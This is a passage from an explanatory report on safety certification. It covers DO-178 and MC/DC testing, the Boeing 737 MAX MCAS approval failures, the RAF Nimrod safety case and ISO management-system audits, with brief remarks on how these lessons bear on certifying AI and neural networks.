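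Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy level B, but the code would pass them even if the programmer had connected C to the wrong sensor. Test 4 would probably expose that mistake. But suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". The faulty code would pass all four tests, and they would still achieve full MC/DC. Yet the spoilers would rise whenever the landing gear carried weight, whether or not the pilot had armed them. A tester who checked the effect of A with C true and B false would catch the error, and would also need only four tests. Whether MC/DC reveals this mistake therefore depends on which four tests the tester chooses.

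Developers have long complained about the expense of MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many respondents to an industry survey thought the cost exorbitant. The National Research Council cites survey results in which 75 per cent of respondents called the cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive, 59 per cent said MC/DC rarely revealed errors, and 12 per cent said it never did. It also cites a comparison that found no discernible difference in remaining faults, some of them serious, between software that had passed at level A and software that had passed at level B. Since MC/DC is the main difference between the levels, the committee inferred that it does little to find the serious defects that remain, at least as developers had applied it to the software in that study.

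Rushby defends the rule by arguing that finding errors during testing is only one of its purposes. Testers must derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests cover. They can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the rule forces engineers to write detailed requirements. It also reveals code that no test based on the requirements can reach. Neither benefit would appear in a count of errors found by MC/DC tests. However, DO-178 explained none of these purposes, so a developer who proposed a cheaper way to test thoroughly could lose both benefits without knowing it.

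### A good record with several explanations

When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Software had also made flying much safer. Accidents in which pilots lost their bearings and flew sound aircraft into the ground once caused half of all aviation deaths, and warning systems that depend on software have nearly eliminated them.

The National Research Council accepted that airliner software had a good record, but argued that this did not prove the value of DO-178 or show that any particular process in it was necessary or worth its cost. The industry had applied everything at once, so there were no similar airliners built without DO-178 for comparison. The standard's rules were also loose enough that evaluators disagreed. One might simply work through a checklist, while another used experience to find numerous deficiencies in the same material,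 and the text gave no way to settle who was right. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents acknowledged that approving authorities were inconsistent. Regulators responded with extra guidance and training, which made evaluations more uniform and also more prescriptive.

Rushby thought the standard worked, but he listed other possible causes of the good record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and committees use their findings to improve the rules. Airliners resemble each other and change slowly, so a general standard suits them. The few companies that make their systems have long experience and a tradition of safety, and may follow the purpose of a rule as well as its letter. The big manufacturers also used to watch their suppliers closely, but by 2011 they were watching them less and sending much of the software work to firms without that safety tradition. If habits outside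 the standard had produced much of the safety, airliner software could become less safe under the same standard as those habits weakened.

Computer security offers a rough comparison, because it had formal certification without aviation's traditions. Under a scheme called the Common Criteria, evaluators examined documents about a product's security features. Microsoft spent millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 certified, but attackers kept finding many serious holes. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was certified, because Microsoft had used better methods to find coding errors. These figures come from Microsoft, through a member of the National Research Council's committee. They suggest that a certificate can be hard to earn and still be weak evidence of the property buyers care about.

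Another puzzle is how evidence of correctness can support a claim about failure rates. Rushby's answer, building on earlier work by other researchers, starts from the chance that a program contains any dangerous flaw at all. The probability of failure is then no greater than

P(the program is flawed) × P(it fails, if flawed)

Nuclear regulators assume that every program is flawed, and typically require enough random testing to show that the chance of a flawed program failing is below one in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that a flawed program will fail, so DO-178 would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in a billion. Rushby did not believe that it did. Judging from known incidents, he thought that recent software might fail once in ten million hours, or more often. If testing of complete aircraft keeps the chance of a flawed program failing to one in 1,000, that failure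 rate implies about one chance in 10,000 of a flaw. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that flight testing, for which developers take no credit under DO-178, may account for much of the safety.

Holloway wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. He observed that without the reasons for past success, it is hard to predict whether the success will continue. The finished argument appears in *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). Holloway and Graydon refused to guess at reasons that the standard and its supporting documents did not give, and they found none for some objectives. Committee members had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but had agreed little about why, and even less about why an objective belonged at one level and not another.

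The exercise also exposed two assumptions in DO-178C. The first is that correct software is safe software, which is reasonable only if the requirements already include everything needed for safety. Holloway and Graydon warned that if the requirements are bad, following DO-178C may only produce software that implements them correctly. Rushby had found that essentially all the flight software failures in the incident reports came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. The second assumption is that the separate safety assessment sets the software's level correctly. If it wrongly puts dangerous software at level D, the developers can meet every objective and still miss critical errors.

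### Nineteen years between versions

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, revised it in 1985 and rewrote it completely as DO-178B in 1992. A joint American and European committee worked for more than six years on the next version, DO-178C, which came out in December 2011. Regulators recognised it in 2013. By comparison, the boiler code's drafters wanted their committee to meet at least every two years.

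Even then the main text changed little. The committee had instructions to keep the new version compatible with the old one where it could, which protected firms that had built their procedures around DO-178B. It put newer methods into supplements on models from which engineers can generate code automatically, on object-oriented programming, and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property. A separate document covers the software tools that developers use.

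The delay gave firms less reason to adopt formal methods, which is a mild case of lock-in. Under DO-178B, an engineer who had proved mathematically that her program could never issue a certain command could propose the proof as an alternative to testing. She had to show that it served the intent of the objective it replaced, but the intent was mostly unwritten, and much of the relevant text used the word "test". Firms would therefore often have to pay for the tests as well as the proof.

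The slow pace had advantages too. New generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so in Rushby's view a cautious committee could keep up with changes to the aircraft, though not with changes in how people write software. Everyone with an interest could take part, and the meetings were open to the public.

Trained neural networks are a harder problem than any of the methods in the supplements. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Suppose a network has to recognise a runway in a camera image. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies the weights to a requirement to multiply them, but this doesn't show whether the network can recognise a runway. No single weight fulfils a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway at dusk", and nobody can write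 requirements detailed enough to specify each weight, so the training examples take the place of those requirements.

MC/DC loses its value for a related reason. The code of a typical network contains few decisions, and most of them are the same simple step repeated many times. A few images might achieve full coverage even though the network could still mistake a motorway for a runway. Rushby saw this difficulty early, writing in slides called *Certification Opportunities for IMA* that it was unproductive to treat a learning system as just another way of implementing software and try to apply DO-178B to it.

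The industry decided to write a separate standard, and in 2019 SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE set up a joint group to draft it as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published guidance in stages and put its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI out to consultation in November 2025. EASA's approach keeps the idea that more dangerous functions need more evidence. It adds data objectives that require developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that their examples represent those conditions. It also concentrates on systems that stop learning before approval, which avoids the question of how to approve a system that changes afterwards.

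Holloway and Graydon write that DO-178C alone would not serve a community whose software developers usually create their own requirements. That describes much of AI development, where the company that trains a model also decides what it should do. Without the separate safety assessment that aviation relies on, such a company could satisfy every objective it had set itself.

### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

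Regulators first approved the 737 in 1967. In June 2012 Boeing applied for approval of the MAX, a version with new, more efficient engines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted it in March 2017. The engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer. When a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

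After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the approval. The panel reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the panel, and its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It had only about five months, and legal limits kept some information from it, but it spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification documents.

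Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots seldom fly. It later extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect and has to move further. Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Hart described the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". MCAS still took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

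Boeing could make that choice because it had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of the five grades, expecting pilots to notice the movement and correct it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor, because regulators do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. A major failure is tolerated up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could therefore have 30 such failures annually and still be within the limit. Those failures would be a nuisance if pilots always coped, but would lead to repeated crashes if they sometimes didn't.

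The assumption about pilots came from the FAA's own guidance that a pilot "will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate high control forces". In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that the working assumption was a response within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the crews in the accidents did not behave as described in the guidance. They faced several alarms at once, caused by the same faulty sensor, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

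On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots brought it back up with the trim switches, they reset MCAS, which pushed it down again, until the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after MCAS again responded to a false reading.

By all accounts, the MCAS software did what its requirements specified and lowered the nose when the sensor reported a high angle. In Rushby's terms it was correct but not perfect, because it met the requirements that engineers wrote but not the ones they should have written. A tester would have counted the fatal command as a pass, so better coding or more MC/DC tests would have made no difference.

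### Where Boeing and the FAA followed the process

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed approval as a new type or only as a changed version of an existing one. FAA staff had no doubt that it qualified as a changed version. Boeing therefore had to show only that the changes, and any areas they affected, met the applicable requirements.

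The rule left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the review because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule, which would have brought the sensors in. The guidance was also written with large structural alterations in mind, and did not treat new software or a new role for the crew as a substantial change.

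Boeing divided its analyses in the same way, presenting each change separately and showing that it met a particular regulation. Some engineers described their work to the panel as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. This resembles box-ticking, although the work was technically demanding. The panel found that no document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and that the fragmented paperwork made it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

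Other parts of the certification process broke down. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments of MCAS as the function grew more powerful, so the FAA was partly reviewing an earlier design. Nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with an MCAS failure. The MAX's official certification record implied that a newer rule on cockpit design applied to the whole aircraft, although Boeing had applied it only in part. Information about MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand the function.

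Some of the rules were out of date. An advisory group recommended changes to the regulation on system safety in 2001, and in 2019 the panel was still urging the FAA to adopt them. The FAA issued a new rule in 2024. The slow revision of DO-178 was therefore not unusual in aviation. The delayed rule covers the safety assessment on which DO-178 depends.

### Letting Boeing's engineers approve Boeing's work

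The FAA has too few specialists to check every calculation, so it delegates. It used to rely on individual engineers whom it had approved but who worked for the manufacturers. Rushby accepted that this might look like a fox guarding the henhouse, but reported that these engineers know their own systems better than an outsider could and allow far more checking than the FAA could do alone. By the time of the MAX, the FAA had authorised Boeing as an organisation, and a unit inside the company made many approvals on the FAA's behalf. In December 2019, for instance, the head of that unit, Elizabeth Pasztor (2019), resubmitted the software certification plan for the 737's flight control computer to the FAA.

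AVweb's *Review Panel* reported that the FAA had delegated too much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found, more specifically, that the FAA had not understood or supervised the work on MCAS well enough. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator understands and supervises the work. The office that supervised Boeing was understaffed, and some of its engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. It knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The panel also heard of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees making decisions for the FAA.

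Boeing was partly to blame for the FAA's ignorance. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The House committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote without Republican support, blamed cost pressure and a culture of concealment at Boeing, as well as weak oversight by the FAA. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical. In January 2020 it judged the certification system sound overall, and it did not think that treating the MAX as a new type would have made the plane safer.

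### Repairs to the aircraft and to the law

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the agency ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual after the first crash. The order relied on pilots to contain the failure, an assumption that had just proved unsafe. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than several other regulators.

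Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had made mistakes, and lost his job that December. An FAA review (2022) lists three faults that the redesign addressed: MCAS relied on a single sensor, issued repeated commands, and had too much power to move the stabiliser. The new software compares both sensors, activates once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the agency also required Boeing to reroute some wiring and airlines to test the sensors. It allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

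Boeing and the FAA had maintained that the original MAX complied with the rules. The House committee replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA also has a say in which employees a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. The Act also required the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

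One provision barred the FAA from approving aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking and displaying alarms, which the 737 lacked. Two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer with the same cockpit, and Congress exempted both versions in return for smaller improvements. Boeing's argument had some merit, since a pilot trained on one layout can make mistakes on another. But it also made every 737 already in service a reason to keep the older design.

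The Act set up an expert panel to examine how Boeing and other manufacturers used their delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference less likely by reorganising the unit that acts for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members.

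## The Nimrod safety case

DO-178 lists the evidence that developers must produce but omits most of the reasons why that evidence should convince anyone. A safety case has to give those reasons in a written argument that links the evidence to the claim of safety. People who dislike checklists often recommend safety cases because it is hard to write a good one without thinking, and AI developers have begun to write them. The Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft gives reason to doubt that goal-based rules prevent box-ticking. Three organisations worked on it for nearly four years but failed to deal with a fire hazard that later killed 14 people.

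### Claim, argument and evidence

In a small example from the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, an operator claims that its aircrew are competent for a particular task and breaks that claim into three smaller ones that it can support with evidence.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The aircrew are competent for the task | They are qualified, in practice and regularly assessed | The three claims below |
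| They are qualified | They passed an approved course under competent instructors | Course approvals, instructors' certificates, training records |
| They are in practice | Before each flight, a supervisor compares their recent flying with a set minimum | The order that sets the minimum, logbooks, records of monthly logbook checks |
| They are regularly assessed | Assessors test them at set intervals | The order that requires the tests, records of the tests |

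The middle column distinguishes a safety case from a file of documents. A logbook shows how much a pilot has flown, but not that anyone would stop a pilot who had flown too little, so the operator also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks. A reviewer can challenge any row by asking, for instance, whether the minimum is high enough or whether the course covered this task.

In a full safety case, this claim would sit several levels below the main claim, that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. If the air force later sends the aircraft somewhere hotter, engineers can check the argument for claims that no longer hold. The manual warns against starting from existing evidence, where each department offers the paperwork it already has and someone assembles "the best argument we can create from the evidence we have".

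### Why Britain turned to safety cases

Before 1974, British law on safety at work was a patchwork of prescriptive rules, most of them added after accidents. The rules could not keep up with new technology. A committee under Lord Robens began a review in 1970, and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced prescribed solutions with general principles. Nuclear sites had needed safety cases since 1965. The Act did not require them, but hazardous industries increasingly used them to show that they complied.

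On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his recommendations resulted in 1992 regulations that required a safety case for offshore installations. He thought the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety. With a safety case, in his words, the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and then keeps discussing it with the regulator.

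The boiler code could specify the thickness of a plate because thousands of boilers failed in the same few ways. Oil platforms differ more from one another, and the people who run one usually know it better than a visiting inspector. The Military Aviation Authority makes a similar point about military aircraft. Airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions, so the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline can each argue for the safety of its own part. An air force keeps adding equipment to its aircraft and sending them on new and dangerous tasks, so someone has to consider the aircraft, its crew and its surroundings together.

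### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230 was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes its last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. A minute later the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and soon a crew member saw flames behind the right-hand engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

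Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, spent two years investigating the wider causes on the government's behalf and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage, and seeped into a bay containing a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit in about 1979 that kept the duct hot during flight, and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989.

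An RAF inquiry had thought a leaking fuel coupling just as likely as an overflow. If Haddon-Cave was right about the overflow, every part of the aircraft was working as its designers intended, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Testing the parts separately would not have revealed the danger. Someone had to ask how the refuelling system could affect the duct, and a safety case should cover that kind of question.

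### How three organisations signed it off

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team was the customer and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

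Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary, which traces the trouble to all three assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a way to document what they already knew. This was poor reasoning even before the accident, because the air-to-air refuelling equipment had been a permanent part of the aircraft for only about half of those years, and the RAF was using the Nimrods more heavily as they aged.

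BAE Systems listed the aircraft's hazards but left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. BAE's engineers had identified roughly the right hazard, but nobody there assessed it properly. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the work, and the review found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the customer signed off the work during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

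The ministry's project team had given the task to a fairly junior person with little supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully before accepting them. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and then approved the work without having read any of the reports. In the third phase, the project team dealt with the hazards that BAE had left open, and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, during this work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

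Several statements in the finished safety case were simply false, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual recounts.

| Subject | Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | A system would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system |
| The hot duct | In use only while starting the engines | In routine use throughout the flight |
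| Insulation on the ducts | It kept the surface cooler than the air inside | It had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

The second row is a case of decoupling. Any Nimrod flight engineer could presumably have corrected it, and mechanics could have corrected the other rows. But none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. The complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton. Cullen had wanted operators to demonstrate safety to themselves, but the Nimrod's operators hardly took part.

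Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's finances. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes repeated reorganisations and a target of cutting the military logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent in about five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The leader of the project team later said he had at times felt abandoned by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them. The pressures also make it harder to blame the safety case method, because an overstretched team might have done any kind of assessment badly.

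### Twelve faults and the "risk case"

Haddon-Cave believed that the Nimrod was an extreme example of a general problem, and listed twelve faults of military safety cases. The documents were too long, sometimes to justify the invoice or to give the report what he called a "thud factor". They used obscure language, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and cost too much for the risks they covered. For old aircraft, consultants often searched through decades of design documents and ignored how the aircraft had deteriorated since. The ministry routinely outsourced the writing to people who might never have seen the aircraft, and who took too little advice from those who flew or repaired it.

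He also objected that people wrote safety cases to comply with a rule, in a repetitive format that some consultancies had left to secretaries. In his account, they argued that an aircraft was safe without examining how it might be unsafe, which made the conclusion self-fulfilling. Auditors then checked the process more than the substance, and the finished document went on a shelf.

He acknowledged that little of this was new. Cullen, who had done more than almost anyone to spread safety cases in Britain, had heard much the same about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

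Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, had also described several traps in his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*. One was the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final, when they can only explain away its defects. Another was the prescriptive safety case, which follows a standard clause by clause or reuses an earlier argument. Kelly thought that organisations should worry when every safety case in an industry starts to look the same. A goal-based rule can produce a uniform method without anyone prescribing one, because the easiest way to write an acceptable argument is to copy one that a regulator has already accepted.

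Diagrams can make this worse. Many safety cases use goal structuring notation, which shows claims, arguments and evidence as linked boxes. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long. He warned that the top box usually contains the claim that the system is safe, which encourages the author to fill in the boxes below until they support it.

He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind everyone that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety. The armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The documents would be short, accessible and easy to understand, with effort in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to define a risk case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. For old aircraft, he agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that it was pointless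 to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written decades earlier. Writers should instead begin with how the aircraft operates now and decide which risks need action first.

The government accepted nearly all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority as a separate regulator. His new name for the safety case, "risk case", did not last. The authority's manual, which dates from at least nine years after the review, still uses "safety case", as does Ministry of Defence guidance, and the manual's definition is close to the one he wanted to replace. He had also wanted the regulator to own each case, but under the manual, whoever is accountable for the aircraft owns it, so that nobody both writes the argument and approves it.

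Practice has been harder to change. The manual reports that audits still found safety cases poorly understood, and that all too often they were collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. The authority refuses to publish a template because people could fill one in with little thought. That is a sensible precaution after Nimrod, though safety cases are harder to compare without a common format.

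### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. But Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages failures like Nimrod because it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. An engineer who has to argue that a fuel bay is safe will look for protective features and may stop when he has found enough. If his job were to work out how the bay could catch fire, he would start with the fuel and the hot surfaces and ask whether they could meet.

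In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) starts from the fact that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and in what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), written by supporters of safety cases, accepts that her criticisms echo the main problems Haddon-Cave found.

Her argument extends to regulators. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that regulators who read a safety case tend to adopt its author's way of thinking when they should act as opponents. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not then suffer from the same bias "in spades". These engineers also review evidence a manufacturer has assembled to show its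 product is acceptable.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) restates Leveson's claim in testable form. Regulators would wrongly conclude that a system is acceptably safe more often under a safety-case regime than under one that requires developers to carry out specified measures and tick them off. The reply conceded that this might be true of the American oil industry, but objected to calling it confirmation bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors seem to treat them alike.

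These replies rest on professional experience, not on a count of errors. The 737 MAX also complicates Ladkin's example, since the people who approved it accepted a false assumption about how pilots would react. But that supports his broader point that the bias is not unique to safety cases. Nimrod also gives some support to Leveson's side. If a rule had required a fire suppression system in every bay with fuel and a hot duct, an inspector could have seen that the bay didn't have one. But someone has to think of the danger before they can write such a rule.

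Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), researchers in the field, rejected some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of a project. But they accepted that confirmation bias was a credible concern. They also pointed out that safety cases are not unusual in lacking proof, since nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) was more pessimistic, and reported research suggesting that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

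Meanwhile, the use of assurance cases has spread. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. It also reports complaints that engineers get too little guidance on building a good argument, and that the arguments do not show how uncertain their writers are.

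### Confidence without knowledge

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a broader version of the problem that can affect any safety work. An activity suffers from probative blindness if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems.

Suppose one system in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a review passes every sound system. If the review also passes 95 of every 100 flawed systems, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If it passes just 10 of every 100 flawed systems, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.1 per cent. The certificate may look the same in both cases, and a customer who can't tell the reviews apart will trust both equally.

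Rae and Alexander looked for real examples in the official reports on four sets of accidents. They listed the safety activities that preceded each accident, then excluded those that were never carried out, had raised concern, were not expected to reveal a problem, or had no bearing on the accident. The remaining activities should have changed people's minds about a danger but did not.

Some of the clearest examples concern the batteries of the Boeing 787, two of which failed in January 2013. The manufacturer scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles, but investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show them. The manufacturer also drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. It documented no other test of this kind, and this one used neither the final design nor the highest operating temperature. Another supplier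 relied on the result in its own analysis, Boeing relied on that supplier, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's work. In the resulting safety assessment, the estimated chance of a cell venting smoke was below one in ten billion per flight hour. Both failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of one or more failures in that time would have been less than about one in 190,000.

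In other cases the test worked and people explained away the result. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, pressure tests showed that the cement sealing the well was not holding. The crew attributed the readings to a previously unknown "bladder effect", changed the test, and accepted a result that still showed a problem. The well blew out and 11 people died. Staff on an Australian government programme to insulate homes knew at first that poor training could endanger installers. After they held risk workshops, the final list of risks left out both training and workplace safety, and four installers later died.

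Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to this blindness, and several were present in the Nimrod work. The people involved already believed the aircraft was safe and wanted evidence to support what the project called "the high level of corporate confidence" in it. They worked apart from the people who flew it, and any serious problem would have been expensive to fix in an aircraft already in service. Rae and Alexander think Haddon-Cave's new name would cause confusion, but they agree with the reason for it, because people who set out to demonstrate safety look for different things from people who set out to find danger.

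Rae and Alexander present these causes as cautious hypotheses. They studied only cases that ended badly, with hindsight, and the same conditions are common in organisations that have no accidents. They propose studying ordinary safety work and asking how often it changes a design or the way people operate a system. A low number would be hard to interpret by itself, since a very good design may need few changes. But 30 years of service, several hundred hazards or a thick report would not show how often safety work leads to such changes.

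## Certified management systems, from ISO 9001 to ISO/IEC 42001

Economists and management scholars have studied certified management systems in ordinary use, much as Rae and Alexander wanted for safety work. This was possible because very many firms hold the certificates and many similar firms do not. The findings are relevant to AI because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has the same structure as older standards such as ISO 9001 and relies on the same kind of audit.

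The most widely used certified management system standard is ISO 9001, on quality management, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

To earn an ISO 9001 certificate, a firm must find out what its customers require, set objectives for quality, document how its staff will meet them, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It chooses most of the objectives itself. Suppose one umbrella maker aims for no more than 1 per cent of its umbrellas to be returned as faulty, while another allows 8 per cent. If both count their returns, investigate when these exceed the limit and record what they changed, both can hold the same certificate, although a customer of the second firm may be eight times as likely to get a faulty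 umbrella.

The auditor examines the process and does not test the umbrellas, so the international rules for certifiers forbid firms from putting the certification mark on their products. The process still has some value to a buyer, because a firm that counts its returns can at least notice when its cloth supplier gets worse.

### The audit cycle and who pays for it

A first certification has two stages. Auditors read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready, then visit the site, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people follow the documented process. The firm must correct any serious failure before the certifier issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return about once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carry out a fuller one before renewal. An accreditation body checks the certifier by reviewing its files and watching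 some of its audits.

Even an honest auditor can miss a lot by checking only a sample of records. If staff break a procedure in 5 per cent of cases and the auditor checks 20 records at random, she has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no breach.

The firm chooses its certifier, pays the bill, and can go elsewhere if it dislikes the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, noted that ISO 14001 shares this arrangement with financial audits and credit ratings. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. A certifier therefore has reasons to be lenient and to save money on the inspection. Boiler insurers had the opposite incentive. The main check on a certifier's leniency is its reputation, which matters only if buyers ask who issued a certificate.

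### Survival, sales and pay under ISO 9001

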